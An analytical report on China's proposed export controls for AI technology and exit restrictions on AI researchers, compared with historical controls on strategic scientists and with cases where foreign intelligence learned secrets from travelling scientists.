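The Straits Times says the size and ranking tests apply to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leakage could harm security or the economy. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's analysis, and the Beijing lawyers both treat training on important data as a separate ground for restriction. On their reading, the draft covers more models, because a very large model needs a licence regardless of its training data.

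The draft would exempt what is already public and also make some exports easier. In an explanation reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the Commerce Ministry promises automatic licences for cases such as open-sourcing a model or doing joint research with foreign resources. Foreign customers could also keep using a restricted model over the internet, because the ministry does not count that as exporting the model's technology.

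Comments closed on 15 November, and it is not clear what the ministry did next. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, says the final scope is still to be decided. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted two days later, also treats the additions as a proposal. Both firms may have written their notes before comments closed, so the notes are weak evidence that the draft was still pending in December.

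One part, which took effect immediately on 16 October, requires exporters of the listed technologies to register certain transfers with the ministry beforehand, including sales of technology to foreign owners and licences for its use abroad. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a social media account of the state broadcaster as saying that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October. Registration is not a licence, but failing to register could count as a breach of technology-trade rules and so meet the first half of the test for an exit ban.

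### An engineer with an unpublished method

Suppose an engineer at a private company in Hangzhou has found a cheaper way to train a model with more than two trillion parameters. The company has not published the method, and she wants to explain it in a talk at a workshop in Singapore. Assume also that the ministry has adopted the draft as written.

The first possible obstacle is her job, which could stop the trip before anyone looks at her slides. If she holds a post with access to state secrets, she needs permission to travel even if her talk contains none. She also needs permission if she is on one of the reported approval lists, although the legal basis for this is unknown. Her employer might also refuse to release her passport.

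When the researcher applies for a passport or reaches the border, officers may ask why she is travelling. Calling the trip a holiday would be risky, because a false answer is itself a ground for refusing her exit under Article 3. If she tells the truth, the officers may ask about the talk. Article 2 is not relevant as long as Singapore remains safe to visit.

Whether the talk would count as a technology export is harder to determine. The State Council's *中华人民共和国技术进出口管理条例* (2001), the regulation behind the catalogue, defines an export as a transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. This includes transfers of technical secrets, technical services and "other" forms of technology transfer. An unpaid talk to a mixed audience is not obviously trade or economic cooperation, and her lawyer could reasonably say so. But officials could reply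 that she had given technical secrets to foreign competitors in the audience.

The NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国出口管制法* (2020), China's Export Control Law, is a separate statute that would be stricter if it applied. It covers military and nuclear items and technology with both civilian and military uses. It controls both moving these items across the border and Chinese citizens supplying them to foreign organisations and individuals. If her method came under this law, even explaining it to a foreign visitor in Beijing could be a violation. Akin notes that the catalogue is not part of the control system for dual-use items, so an entry in the catalogue would not by itself bring her method under the law.

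If the talk counts as exporting a restricted technology, she or her company needs a licence first. Under the Commerce Ministry's 2009 licensing rules (*禁止出口限制出口技术管理办法*), provincial officials have 30 working days to check an application for trade and technical concerns. If the method is a state secret, a separate secrecy review must come first. If she hears in April that a May workshop has accepted her talk, she may not get the licence in time.

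Publishing the method first would help, because the draft excludes what is already public. It is less clear whether she may publish it without a licence. The ministry promises automatic licences for open-source releases, but its examples do not include the first publication of a method in an academic paper. Until officials clarify this, a cautious company might release code with the paper and apply for the automatic licence.

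A researcher flying abroad to give a talk may not yet have broken any rule when she arrives at the airport, because she hasn't given the talk. The technology ground in Order No. 841 applies to someone who has committed a violation. But Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether cloud storage, remote access, conversations or portable devices could amount to a transfer across the border. If she has already emailed her slides to the organisers, officials could argue that she committed a violation then. If she has sent nothing, they could still claim under Article 12 of the 2013 law that she may endanger national security.

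If she gives the talk and comes home, officials could stop her next trip instead. They could ban her from leaving for up to three years by classifying the talk as unlawful activity abroad that endangered national security. A ban on the technology ground would have no stated time limit, and Article 4 contains no rule for choosing between the two grounds.

### The dispute over discretion and notice

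Critics worry that the order gives officials too much freedom to decide whom it covers. It promises written reasons for a ban and a way to challenge it, but under Article 6 officials can withhold both by invoking national security. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, told ETV Bharat that because China now defines national security so broadly, people could easily face bans "without even these basic procedural protections promised in the text."

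The National Immigration Administration says that the order places no extra controls on ordinary citizens and will not affect tourism, family visits, study or business, according to *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. An unnamed professor at China People's Police University adds that the technology ground requires both a violation and a possible danger to security, and therefore does not affect normal academic exchange.

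The professor's reading of the two conditions is correct, and it is a fair reply to anyone who describes the order as a general ban on travel by technology staff. It is a weaker reply to Jia, because both conditions depend on officials' judgment. Greenberg Traurig notes that the order does not explain when someone is likely to endanger industrial or technological security, and the firm knew of no implementing rules or guidance. The administration's assurance about ordinary citizens is of limited comfort to an engineer whose work the state considers strategic.

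The exception to the notice rule could be especially broad in technology cases. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. If officials apply that view to Article 6, they could decide that giving notice might affect national security in almost any case about leaked AI technology. The researcher might then learn of the ban only at passport control, without the reasons needed to contest it.

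Companies have a reason to be cautious even before officials intervene. Song and Guan recommend that companies check core technical staff before foreign trips, keep written records and set clear limits on what employees may discuss. A company that follows this advice may cancel a talk the Commerce Ministry would have allowed, because it loses little by keeping an engineer at home but could face an investigation if she says too much.

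## How have states restricted their strategic scientists, then and now?

Governments were restricting scientists' movements long before AI became strategic. Usually, scientists accepted limits on travel and contact when they joined a secret program or received a security clearance. China's reported approval lists also cover engineers at private companies who may never have handled state secrets. Restrictions on people like them also have precedents, the closest of which is American.

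### Los Alamos, 1943–1945

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb program, at first planned to put the scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory in uniform. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, he backed down because of objections from many of the scientists whom J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, was trying to recruit. The New Mexico site still became a military post, with one fence around the technical area, another around the whole community, and military police at the gates.

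At first, Los Alamos residents could leave the immediate area only in emergencies. From autumn 1944 they could make trips nearby, though not to Santa Fe or Albuquerque, and army security men watched the local towns. A scientist who wanted to visit another laboratory needed Oppenheimer's approval and clearance from the security office. Families lived inside the fence too. Residents had to register their travel plans and show passes at the gates, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Guarding science*.

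From December 1943, censors read all personal mail at Los Alamos. The security office also reviewed telegrams and listened to some long-distance calls. According to the Nuclear Museum, residents could not tell anyone where they lived, what they were working on or who else was there. The project classified everyone who worked on it as an "engineer". Prominent scientists travelled under code names, and Oppenheimer, who also had a bodyguard, was "James Oberhelm". Hiding the names made sense because a foreign physicist who learned that so many nuclear specialists had moved to the same remote place could have guessed why.

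Oppenheimer wanted people to talk freely inside the laboratory and started a weekly technical colloquium. Groves complained that it covered too much of the overall project, and the two men agreed that scientists could attend but technicians could not. This left the laboratory very closed to the outside but fairly open within, so a single disloyal scientist could learn a great deal. Two scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed weapons information to the Soviet Union without knowing about each other.

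The Department of Energy concludes that the security worries were justified. But Fuchs and Hall worked under the same travel limits and censorship as everybody else, so the controls did not stop people determined to leak. The controls may still have prevented careless disclosures, which would be much more common in a town full of people proud of their work.

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the travel restrictions ended in the months after the war, although the fence stayed. By then the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the project's existence public.

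### Qian Xuesen and the Chinese students

The next American exit controls applied to foreigners, most of whom had no secrets. About 5,000 Chinese students and scientists were in the United States when the Communists took power in China in 1949. *Transnational Science during the Cold War* (Wang 2010) finds that the State Department at first encouraged them to go home, hoping they would spread American influence there. Around 1,000 returned in 1949 and 1950. But the Korean War and the anti-communist mood it intensified soon turned the government against letting them go.

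Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-shen in American documents) was a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) who had worked on classified projects. In 1950 the authorities revoked his security clearance on charges that he had been a member of the Communist Party. He planned to return to China, and they arrested him that summer. After his release he was under a deportation order, but the government forbade him to leave.

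The ban lasted until 1955. Caltech's *Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-Shen)* describes Qian as living under house arrest and constant surveillance, allowed to teach but not to do classified research. During this time he wrote *Engineering Cybernetics* (1954), a book on the control of complex systems. So the government kept him out of China while he published new work that Chinese engineers could read.

For the other students, the legal basis was regulations issued in June 1951 under the Passport Control Act of 1918, which let the president control the departure of foreigners. That September, 21 Chinese students boarded the liner *President Cleveland* to go home. When the ship stopped in Honolulu, officials prevented nine of them from reboarding. The immigration service warned them by letter that they faced a $5,000 fine or up to five years in prison if they tried to leave. Many others, especially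 in science, technology, agriculture and medicine, soon received similar letters.

In *Peking story*, a press statement of May 1954, the United States Delegation to the Geneva Conference said the government had temporarily denied exit permits to 120 students for security reasons. It said the students could communicate with anyone and take any job, and only had to report their address and occupation in writing every three months. The delegation also claimed that the government had not detained any of the Chinese in the United States. That claim is hard to reconcile with Qian's arrest, but it may be roughly right about the ordinary students, most of whom found jobs in universities or industry.

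If so, this was an exit control with almost no contact restriction. The students could not leave the country, but they could lecture, publish and write to colleagues in China.

The students complained that they were being kept from leaving only because of their technical training, which they said had involved no secrets. The Harvard Crimson (1954) reported on a petition to President Eisenhower in which a student named Huang and 25 others said they had never had access to classified information. Some had left wives and children behind and had not seen them for several years.

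By then, senior officials no longer put much weight on the security argument. A confidential State Department telegram of May 1954, *The Secretary of State to the United States Delegation*, says the government would have to hold "very few if any" of those who still wanted to go. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wanted a British intermediary to get as much bargaining value as possible from their release. He added that the prospects for Americans held in China might influence how the Justice Department judged individual cases.

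The measure was first meant to protect technical knowledge, but it had also given the government people it could trade. This makes Beijing's reported fear of foreign arrests easier to understand, since Chinese officials can point to the cases of both Qian and Meng Wanzhou.

The State Department's *Telegram 678 to Geneva* reports that Qian's was the only restraining order in force since 24 March 1955, and that the government revoked it on 3 August. Caltech dates the revocation to 4 August and says that in exchange China returned American pilots captured in the Korean War. Qian booked a passage for 17 September, also on the *President Cleveland*.

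It is doubtful that the policy served American interests. It probably reduced the number of scientists who went back to China. The Committee on Educational Interchange Policy, an American body that studied the episode in 1956, counted about 150 Chinese whom the US government had held for their technical skills. Only 39 of them seem to have left by the end of 1955, after the others had spent four years finding jobs and settling. But Qian later organised China's missile program, and Wang thinks the Chinese government launched it largely because he had returned. Some scientists also got around the ban by travelling to a third country first, according to Wang (2010), in *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976*.

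Dan Kimball, a Navy under-secretary who had tried to keep Qian in the United States, called Qian's treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did." Qian had decided to leave before the government banned him from leaving, so the accusation and the loss of his clearance probably did more to drive him away than the detention.

### American passports and clearances

The United States also restricted its own citizens in the 1950s, mostly for their politics. In 1952 the State Department refused a passport to the chemist Linus Pauling, who wanted to attend a London meeting on protein structure, because it considered the trip contrary to the country's interests. The department objected to his political activities and was not protecting any secret about proteins. It gave him a limited passport later that year and an ordinary one after he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954.

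The artist Rockwell Kent took a similar refusal to court. According to the Supreme Court's official report of the case, the Passport Office had told him that he was a Communist and had long followed the party line. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Court ruled five to four against the government. Henson (1958), in *Constitutional Law*, writes that the Court held that the right to travel is a constitutionally protected liberty and that Congress had not authorised the secretary of state to limit it on such grounds.

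On the same day, the Supreme Court decided *Dayton v. Dulles*, the case of a physicist, Weldon Dayton, who had applied for a passport to take up a research post in India. The majority found that the government had refused him for reasons the Court had just ruled out in *Kent*. It did not decide whether his hearing had been fair.

*Kent* limited the State Department more than it limited Congress, because the Court based its ruling on what Congress had authorised. The case concerned a traveller's beliefs and associations, and the Court did not decide what the government could do about someone who knew secrets. In 1981 the Court allowed the government to revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's agents abroad.

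Today's American rules depend on access to secrets. The main one is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, which the director signed in December 2016. It applies to people who have access to classified information or hold a sensitive position. They must report unofficial foreign travel and foreign contacts, as Jones (2017) explained to Defense Logistics Agency staff in *Employees, contractors must now report all foreign travel, other activities* when the directive took effect.

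Many of these people work for private companies. *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*, from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that oversees contractors' security, reports over a million cleared employees at 12,000 facilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders* extends the reporting duty to cleared staff at the nuclear companies the commission licenses.

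The directive does more than impose a duty to report. Agency heads may also disapprove a private trip, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. A disapproval is not an exit ban, because border officers do not enforce it, but a cleared engineer who flies anyway risks losing the clearance and probably the job. Someone who finds this intolerable can give up the clearance and look for other work. The directive does not cover an AI researcher at an American company who has no clearance, however important the work.

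### Closed cities and exit refusals in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union kept its nuclear weapons designers in closed cities. The best known was Arzamas-16, which the government built around the monastery town of Sarov and removed from public maps. Scientists and their families lived behind a guarded perimeter, much as they did at Los Alamos, but the Soviet restrictions lasted for decades. Sarov is still a closed city, although its location and purpose are no longer secret.

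The Soviet space program kept even the names of its leading engineers secret. Sergei Korolev led the design of the rockets that launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first human in 1961, but Soviet newspapers referred to him only as the "Chief Designer". He wrote for Pravda under the pen name K. Sergeyev. The public learned who he was from his obituary in January 1966.

Soviet citizens needed an exit visa to go abroad, so the authorities could keep scientists at home without a special rule. They often justified refusals by citing the applicant's past access to secrets. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, lost his access to secret work in 1968 after he published an essay on peace and intellectual freedom. Seven years later, the government still cited his knowledge of state secrets when it refused to let him collect the Nobel Peace Prize in Oslo. His wife, Elena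 Bonner, who was already abroad for medical treatment, accepted it for him.

This shows how broadly a state can apply such a ground when it has no time limit. Some of what Sakharov knew about weapons may still have been sensitive in 1975, but the government also had an obvious political reason to keep a dissident away from a large foreign audience. Outsiders could not tell which reason mattered more.

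The Soviet authorities could also refuse to let scientists' relatives leave the country. In 1981 Sakharov and Bonner went on hunger strike until the authorities let their daughter-in-law, who had designed no weapons, join her husband in the United States.

### Russia since the 1990s

Post-Soviet Russia limited how long travel restrictions could last. Under its 1996 law on leaving and entering the country, the state may restrict a person's foreign travel for up to five years after they last had access to the more sensitive classes of secrets. A commission can extend the restriction to a maximum of ten years in total.

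In 2019 Russia's science ministry sent its institutes rules for meeting foreigners inside Russia. Researchers had to give five days' notice, bring at least one Russian colleague and file a report afterwards. Foreign visitors were to leave recording devices and watches at the door. The rules applied to researchers at ordinary institutes, whether or not they had access to secrets. Scientists mocked the rules and called them unworkable, and a new minister withdrew them in February 2020.

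The threat of prosecution has outlasted those rules. In 2022 and 2023, Russian authorities arrested three hypersonics specialists from one institute in Novosibirsk, Anatoly Maslov, Alexander Shiplyuk and Valery Zvegintsev, on treason charges. All three had presented research abroad or published it internationally. In 2024, after closed trials, courts sentenced Maslov to 14 years in prison and Shiplyuk to 15. Shiplyuk's case reportedly concerned a 2017 conference in China.

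In a 2023 open letter defending the three men, colleagues at the institute wrote that it had repeatedly checked their talks and papers for restricted information and found none. Because the trials were closed, outsiders cannot compare this claim with the prosecution's evidence. If the colleagues are right, official clearance did not protect the scientists once the security service disagreed. Other researchers then have reason to refuse invitations that their institutes would approve, even if Russia does not stop them from travelling.

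### The missing names of China's bomb scientists

Wang Ganchang was well known abroad before he joined China's nuclear weapons program. He took his doctorate in Berlin under the physicist Lise Meitner. In 1956 he went to Dubna, a research centre near Moscow that the socialist countries ran jointly, where he became deputy director and led the team that discovered a new particle in 1959. The Chinese leadership then asked him to work on the bomb. According to 毛 (2025), a journalist at the Chinese newspaper Kepu Shibao, Wang accepted without hesitation, took the name "Wang Jing" and disappeared from public science for 17 years.

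The article celebrates Wang's patriotism and his later admission to the Communist Party, so it is not a neutral account of how freely he agreed. Its reports of his false name and long absence are less doubtful because they do not depend on his motives.

Deng Jiaxian studied in the United States and went home in 1950, before the American ban. When he joined the program in 1958, he could not tell his wife what he would be doing or where. Liu reports in *How China’s ‘father of 2 bombs’ only emerged from the shadows* that Deng also could not visit his seriously ill mother, and reached her deathbed only after the first successful test in October 1964. The public learned his name a month before he died in 1986.

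Yu Min, a leading theorist of the hydrogen bomb, remained anonymous even longer, for more than 30 years, until the government declassified files in 1998, according to Caixin Global's *China’s ‘Father of the H-Bomb’ Dies at 93* (2019).

China announced its nuclear tests at the time but kept secret who had made the bomb. Deng and Yu remained anonymous for more than two decades after the first test. One plausible reason is that Yu was still working on weapons. He helped develop smaller warheads and a neutron bomb in the 1980s, and foreign intelligence services would have been interested in his colleagues and travel. Officials may also have kept the names secret out of habit, since they rarely get into trouble for keeping a name secret too long.

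### Taiwan and South Korea

Democracies also restrict technical staff in commercially important fields, but under published laws with narrower aims. Taiwan's law on relations with mainland China, amended in 2022, requires people who work on "national core key technologies" with state funding or investment above a set threshold to get approval before travelling to the mainland. These technologies include advanced chipmaking. The requirement normally continues for three years after the work ends, and people who travel without approval can be fined NT$2 million to NT$10 million.

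The Taiwanese rule covers private companies if the state has put enough money into the work. It restricts travel only to mainland China, so an engineer at such a company can still fly to Tokyo or San Francisco without approval. That scope closely fits Taiwan's main worry, which is that mainland companies will obtain its technology. It also means the rule barely affects what most other countries can learn from Taiwanese engineers.

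South Korea focuses on job changes. Under a 2022 law on strategic industries such as semiconductors and batteries, companies can have key specialists formally designated if the specialists consent. A company can then sign contracts with them that restrict moves to foreign competitors for a period after they leave. If it fears a leak, it can ask the government for a specialist's entry and exit records.

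A designated Korean engineer does not need permission to travel for a holiday or a conference. But travel records would show a former employee's frequent trips to a country where a competitor is based, which could help the company notice a secret job there. How voluntary the consent is depends on the employer, since an engineer who refuses may not get the most interesting projects.

### How China's AI controls compare

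| Control | Who | Legal basis | Families covered? | Contact limited? | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Laboratory staff and residents | Wartime military control of the site | Yes, if resident | Yes, including censored mail | Until shortly after the war |
| US hold on Chinese scientists | Chinese nationals with technical skills | 1918 passport act; 1952 immigration act | No general rule | Generally no; Qian under surveillance | Up to about five years |
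| US passport refusals | Citizens with suspected communist ties | State Department regulation, until *Kent* | No | No | Until the department relented or a court intervened |
| US clearance holders | Staff with secret access or sensitive posts | Directive 3 | No separate approval duty | Must report foreign contacts | While in the post |
| Soviet secrecy | Weapons scientists and others with secret access | Exit visas and secrecy rules | Often | Yes | Often indefinite |
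| Russia today | People with past access to sensitive secrets | 1996 exit law | No | Secrecy law and treason prosecutions | Up to five years, extendable to ten |
| China's bomb program | Scientists in the program | State secrecy | Relatives kept uninformed | Yes | 17 to more than 30 years |
| Taiwan | Staff in state-funded core technologies | Cross-strait relations law | No | No general limit | During the work and normally three years after |
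| South Korea | Designated specialists | 2022 strategic industries law | No | Limits on disclosing secrets and changing jobs | Set by contract |
| China's AI staff | People with strategically important work | Not publicly known | Some | Reported debriefings in 2025 | No known end |

Several features of the Chinese AI measures are ordinary by these standards. Americans with security clearances also report their foreign trips, and some Taiwanese engineers at private companies need approval to travel. Controls on relatives are less common today, but the Soviet Union imposed them, and according to Bloomberg, China has had similar rules for the families of nuclear scientists.

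The greater difference is in how a person comes under control. An American engineer knows whether she has a clearance, and a Taiwanese engineer can check whether his project receives enough state funding for the rules to apply. Both can also find out when their obligations end. Chinese AI staff reportedly have to wait for an official to tell them, and a researcher at a private company could come under control by doing unusually good work, without ever signing a secrecy agreement.

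In this respect, the best precedent is the United States' refusal to let Chinese students go home. Like China's approval requirement, it depended on what people knew how to do, applied to many who had no secrets, and left them free to work for private employers and publish. But the United States was restricting foreigners under a regulation it had issued, with a written penalty, whereas China's requirement applies to its own citizens and no one has published the rule.

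China's nuclear program took Wang Ganchang out of public science and gave him another name, even though he was internationally known. A foreign physicist in 1965 might have wondered whether he was still alive. There is no report of China hiding AI staff in this way. Their earlier papers are still online, many of their employers advertise what they build, and founders such as Manus's Xiao Hong continue to appear in the news. A foreign AI researcher today may know whom to invite to a conference but not whether that person can come.

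## What have foreign governments learned when scientists travelled?

Foreign governments have learned some important secrets from scientists who travelled. In the clearest case, they learned about a Soviet biological weapons program that breached a treaty and employed tens of thousands of people. But governments have also learned secrets from people who never went abroad, and some weapons programs stayed hidden even though their scientists had contact with foreign colleagues.

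### What a trip abroad offers

Scientists who travel abroad can talk where their own government cannot easily listen. Some states send minders, but minders cannot follow every conversation at a busy event.

A foreign specialist can also learn from ordinary talk about science. If a visitor asks detailed questions about a problem that none of her papers mention, she may be working on it. If she dismisses a method as hopeless and seems to know this from experience, her answer may reveal that she has tried it.

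These conclusions depend on the listener's expertise, and governments can easily get them wrong. In an excerpt from his book *Spy Schools*, the journalist Daniel Golden cites a former CIA officer's account of Iraqi chemists and biologists who kept appearing at international symposia, where they gave papers and took copious notes. Reports of this helped persuade the George W. Bush administration, wrongly, that Iraq was still developing weapons of mass destruction. Iraqi chemists who weren't working on weapons would have had much the same reasons to attend.

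Intelligence officers also go to conferences to recruit. Golden notes that the right conference may have dozens of professors who interest them, compared with one or two at a university. Conferences matter most when officers have no base in the scientist's country. The United States has had no diplomatic presence in Iran since students seized its embassy in 1979, so CIA officers have to recruit Iranians abroad or online, according to Schectman and Sharafedin's Reuters investigation of the agency's Iranian network.

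Someone who is already a source can use a trip to meet their contacts. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, volunteered to the CIA in 1960, and his information about Soviet missiles proved critical during the Cuban missile crisis. All substantive meetings with him took place in the West while he was travelling with Soviet delegations, according to *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003), a history by a retired CIA officer in the agency's own journal.

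A traveller can also refuse to go home. Defectors can answer questions for years, but they lose access to new secrets when they leave. An intelligence service may therefore prefer a well-placed source to return to work.

### Vladimir Pasechnik and Biopreparat

Vladimir Pasechnik directed the Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad. In late October 1989, during a business trip to France, he asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. British intelligence checked his identity and flew him to England within hours, according to *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006). British officials then questioned him over several years. The British press first named him in January 1993, in an article in *The Spectator* (1993).

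Pasechnik's institute belonged to Biopreparat, a network that the Soviet leadership set up in 1973 and 1974 to develop and produce biological weapons under the cover of civilian biotechnology. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) describes 52 sites that probably employed at least 50,000 people at the network's height, though other estimates are 30,000 to 40,000. Genuinely civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. The Ministry of Defence had its own laboratories, probably with another 15,000 staff.

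In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Biopreparat already existed when the country ratified the treaty in 1975. Pasechnik arrived in Paris about 15 years after the network was created.

Western governments had suspicions at the time. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility. The CIA blamed weapons research, while Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. That year a senior British official still called the biological threat "nebulous", according to Davis.

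Christopher Davis worked in British defence intelligence and helped question Pasechnik. In Frontline's interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, he says that he and his colleagues firmly believed by the mid-to-late 1980s that the Soviet Union had a substantial secret program. They knew "quite a lot of the bones" but lacked detail about the weapons, and many academics were sceptical. Davis has an interest in saying that the intelligence staff had been right, but his admission that they could not prove their case until Pasechnik arrived makes his account more believable.

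Pasechnik showed that the program was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had thought, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Analysts had debated whether the Soviet Union wanted biological weapons only for the battlefield or also for strategic use, meaning attacks that could decide a whole war. Pasechnik's information convinced Davis that a large part of the program was strategic. It included work on plague and smallpox, which spread from person to person and could devastate a civilian population. Soviet scientists were also trying to engineer antibiotic-resistant germs.

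A junior scientist on the same trip might have revealed much less. Zilinskas explains that most of the scientists, engineers and technicians in the program did not know its ultimate purpose, because officials gave every secret project a cover story. Work on a dangerous virus, for example, was described as vaccine development. A young Biopreparat microbiologist could have spent a week in Paris, talked openly about her work, and left her hosts believing that she developed vaccines.

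People-based verification relies on the premise that large groups struggle to keep secrets. Biopreparat weakens that premise because, although it was very large, far fewer people knew enough to expose it. A state could therefore protect much of a secret by restricting a few hundred senior people. The Soviet Union let at least one of its institute directors travel to the West, and he defected.

### What changed after the defection

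The British and American governments first used Pasechnik's information in private. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010), which draws on internal Soviet documents, reports that the two countries' ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990. The next day, the Politburo member responsible for military industry sent the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev a selective account of the biological weapons program. President George H. W. Bush discussed the matter with Gorbachev at Camp David in June.

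Soviet officials knew that Pasechnik could expose them, but they continued the cover-up. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed exchanging some information with the United States. The defence minister objected that this would contradict years of Soviet claims, and the Foreign Ministry backed down. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was still telling his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

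The protests did lead to inspections. In January 1991 a small British and American team, including Davis, visited four supposedly civilian facilities over two weeks. The hosts had cleaned up beforehand and prepared cover stories. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the team entered a large steel chamber where the hosts said the light did not work. When a colleague handed Davis a torch, one of the hosts seized his hand and held on for several minutes. The inside of the chamber's door was heavily dented. Davis took this as evidence of explosive tests with germs, but his hosts said that workmen had used a hammer to make the door fit.

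The dents alone would have been weak evidence, since heavy doors get damaged in many ways, but they were more persuasive to people who already had a senior insider's account of the program. The visit also let Western governments see the equipment, which Pasechnik could not show them because he had left. Hoffman reports that the visitors came away even more suspicious.

In December 1991 a Soviet delegation made the reverse trip, touring former American biological weapons sites, and found old equipment rusting and buildings used for other purposes. One member, Ken Alibek (then Kanatjan Alibekov), a senior deputy director of Biopreparat, later said the tour persuaded him that the United States had no offensive program. Soviet officials had long justified their own work by saying that the Americans were doing the same, so a trip abroad could undermine a scientist's reasons for keeping the secret.

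Alibek fled to the United States with his family in 1992. In *Biohazard*, he claims to have given American officials their "first comprehensive picture" of Biopreparat. The claim is plausible even though Pasechnik had defected three years earlier, because Pasechnik had run one institute and Alibek had helped run the whole network. Early in 1992, Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, had told British officials that the program had continued and promised to try to close it.

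The defection's role in ending the program is unclear. Gorbachev had approved a secret decree in 1987 to scale the program back gradually, according to Zilinskas, and the Soviet collapse soon cut its funding. The defection's effect on Western knowledge is much clearer. Without the defection, Western governments might have lacked the confidence to accuse Moscow directly, and the 1991 visits might not have taken place.

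### Heisenberg in Zurich

On 18 December 1944 Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Germany's nuclear program, gave a lecture in Zurich, in neutral Switzerland. The Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, sent Moe Berg, a former professional baseball catcher who spoke several languages, to attend posing as a Swiss physics student. Berg carried a pistol and was to shoot Heisenberg if he heard any sign that Germany was close to building an atomic bomb, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Baseball Player-Turned-Spy Who Went Undercover*.

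Heisenberg lectured on an unrelated area of physics, and Berg did not shoot. Berg probably did not follow much of the lecture. His biographer, Nicholas Dawidoff, notes that Berg's German was rusty and that he had no formal education in physics. Berg probably judged the tone partly from the faces of the physicists around him. Heisenberg also reportedly let slip during the visit that he expected Germany to lose the war, which was a useful hint because the head of a nearly successful bomb project might have been more hopeful.

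Other American investigators had already found evidence that the German program posed little danger. Berg's visit added some reassurance that they had not missed anything. It would have been more valuable if a physicist had been there to question Heisenberg, although Heisenberg might then have been more careful. A misjudgement could also have led Berg to kill Heisenberg over a bomb that Germany was nowhere near building.

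### Vanunu and Amiri

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's secret nuclear site near Dimona and took photographs inside it. He left the country after losing his job, and in 1986 he told his story to The Sunday Times in London. The newspaper had nuclear experts question him before it published. They estimated that Israel had enough material for 100 to 200 weapons, far more than most outsiders had assumed.

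Foreign governments already believed that Israel had nuclear weapons, so Vanunu probably changed public knowledge more than theirs. He had taken the photographs in Israel, and he needed to be abroad mainly for safety and for time with people who could test his claims. But Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him shortly before the article appeared, and an Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. After his release in 2004, Israel barred him from leaving the country and restricted his contact with foreigners, and it renewed those orders for years.

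It is less certain what anyone learned from Shahram Amiri, a university researcher who worked for Iran's Atomic Energy Organization. In 2009 he disappeared in Saudi Arabia while on a pilgrimage to Mecca. A year later, after conflicting videos about his whereabouts surfaced, he walked into the Pakistani embassy in Washington and said American officials had abducted him, according to PBS's *Nuclear scientist in Iran executed for treason* (2016). American officials said he had defected willingly, as JURIST's *Iran executes nuclear scientist for defecting to US* (2016) reports.

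Amiri returned to Tehran, where the authorities welcomed him as a hero but later secretly detained and tried him. Iran executed him in 2016. A judiciary spokesman said Amiri had given the United States "vital information", according to Fortune (2016). The spokesman also claimed that Amiri had access to top secret material, but New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) notes that big questions remain about how and why he disappeared.

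Neither government's account is neutral, because Iran had to justify executing Amiri and the United States had to answer an accusation of kidnapping him. Both governments suggest that he cooperated in some way, but neither has published what he disclosed. American officials also suggested in 2010 that he returned to Iran because he feared for his family there.

### Conferences aimed at Iranian scientists

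The CIA also created reasons for Iranian scientists to travel. Golden reports that, beginning under George W. Bush, the agency secretly paid for scientific conferences in friendly or neutral countries so that its officers could approach Iranian nuclear specialists and urge them to defect. Each conference cost between $500,000 and $2 million. Neither the host institutes nor the other participants knew about the CIA's role. Iran sometimes allowed its scientists to attend, under guard, because it wanted them to keep up with research and meet suppliers.

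Most of this comes from unnamed former intelligence officers, including the claim that enough scientists defected to slow Iran's nuclear weapons work. Former officers may remember such operations as more successful than they were. But Golden found some independent support for one story, about a centrifuge engineer who defected and then earned a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). An MIT professor remembered a young man in his laboratory who had worked on centrifuges in Iran. Another academic said that a defector from the Iranian program had earned a doctorate at MIT, although MIT administrators denied knowing about it.

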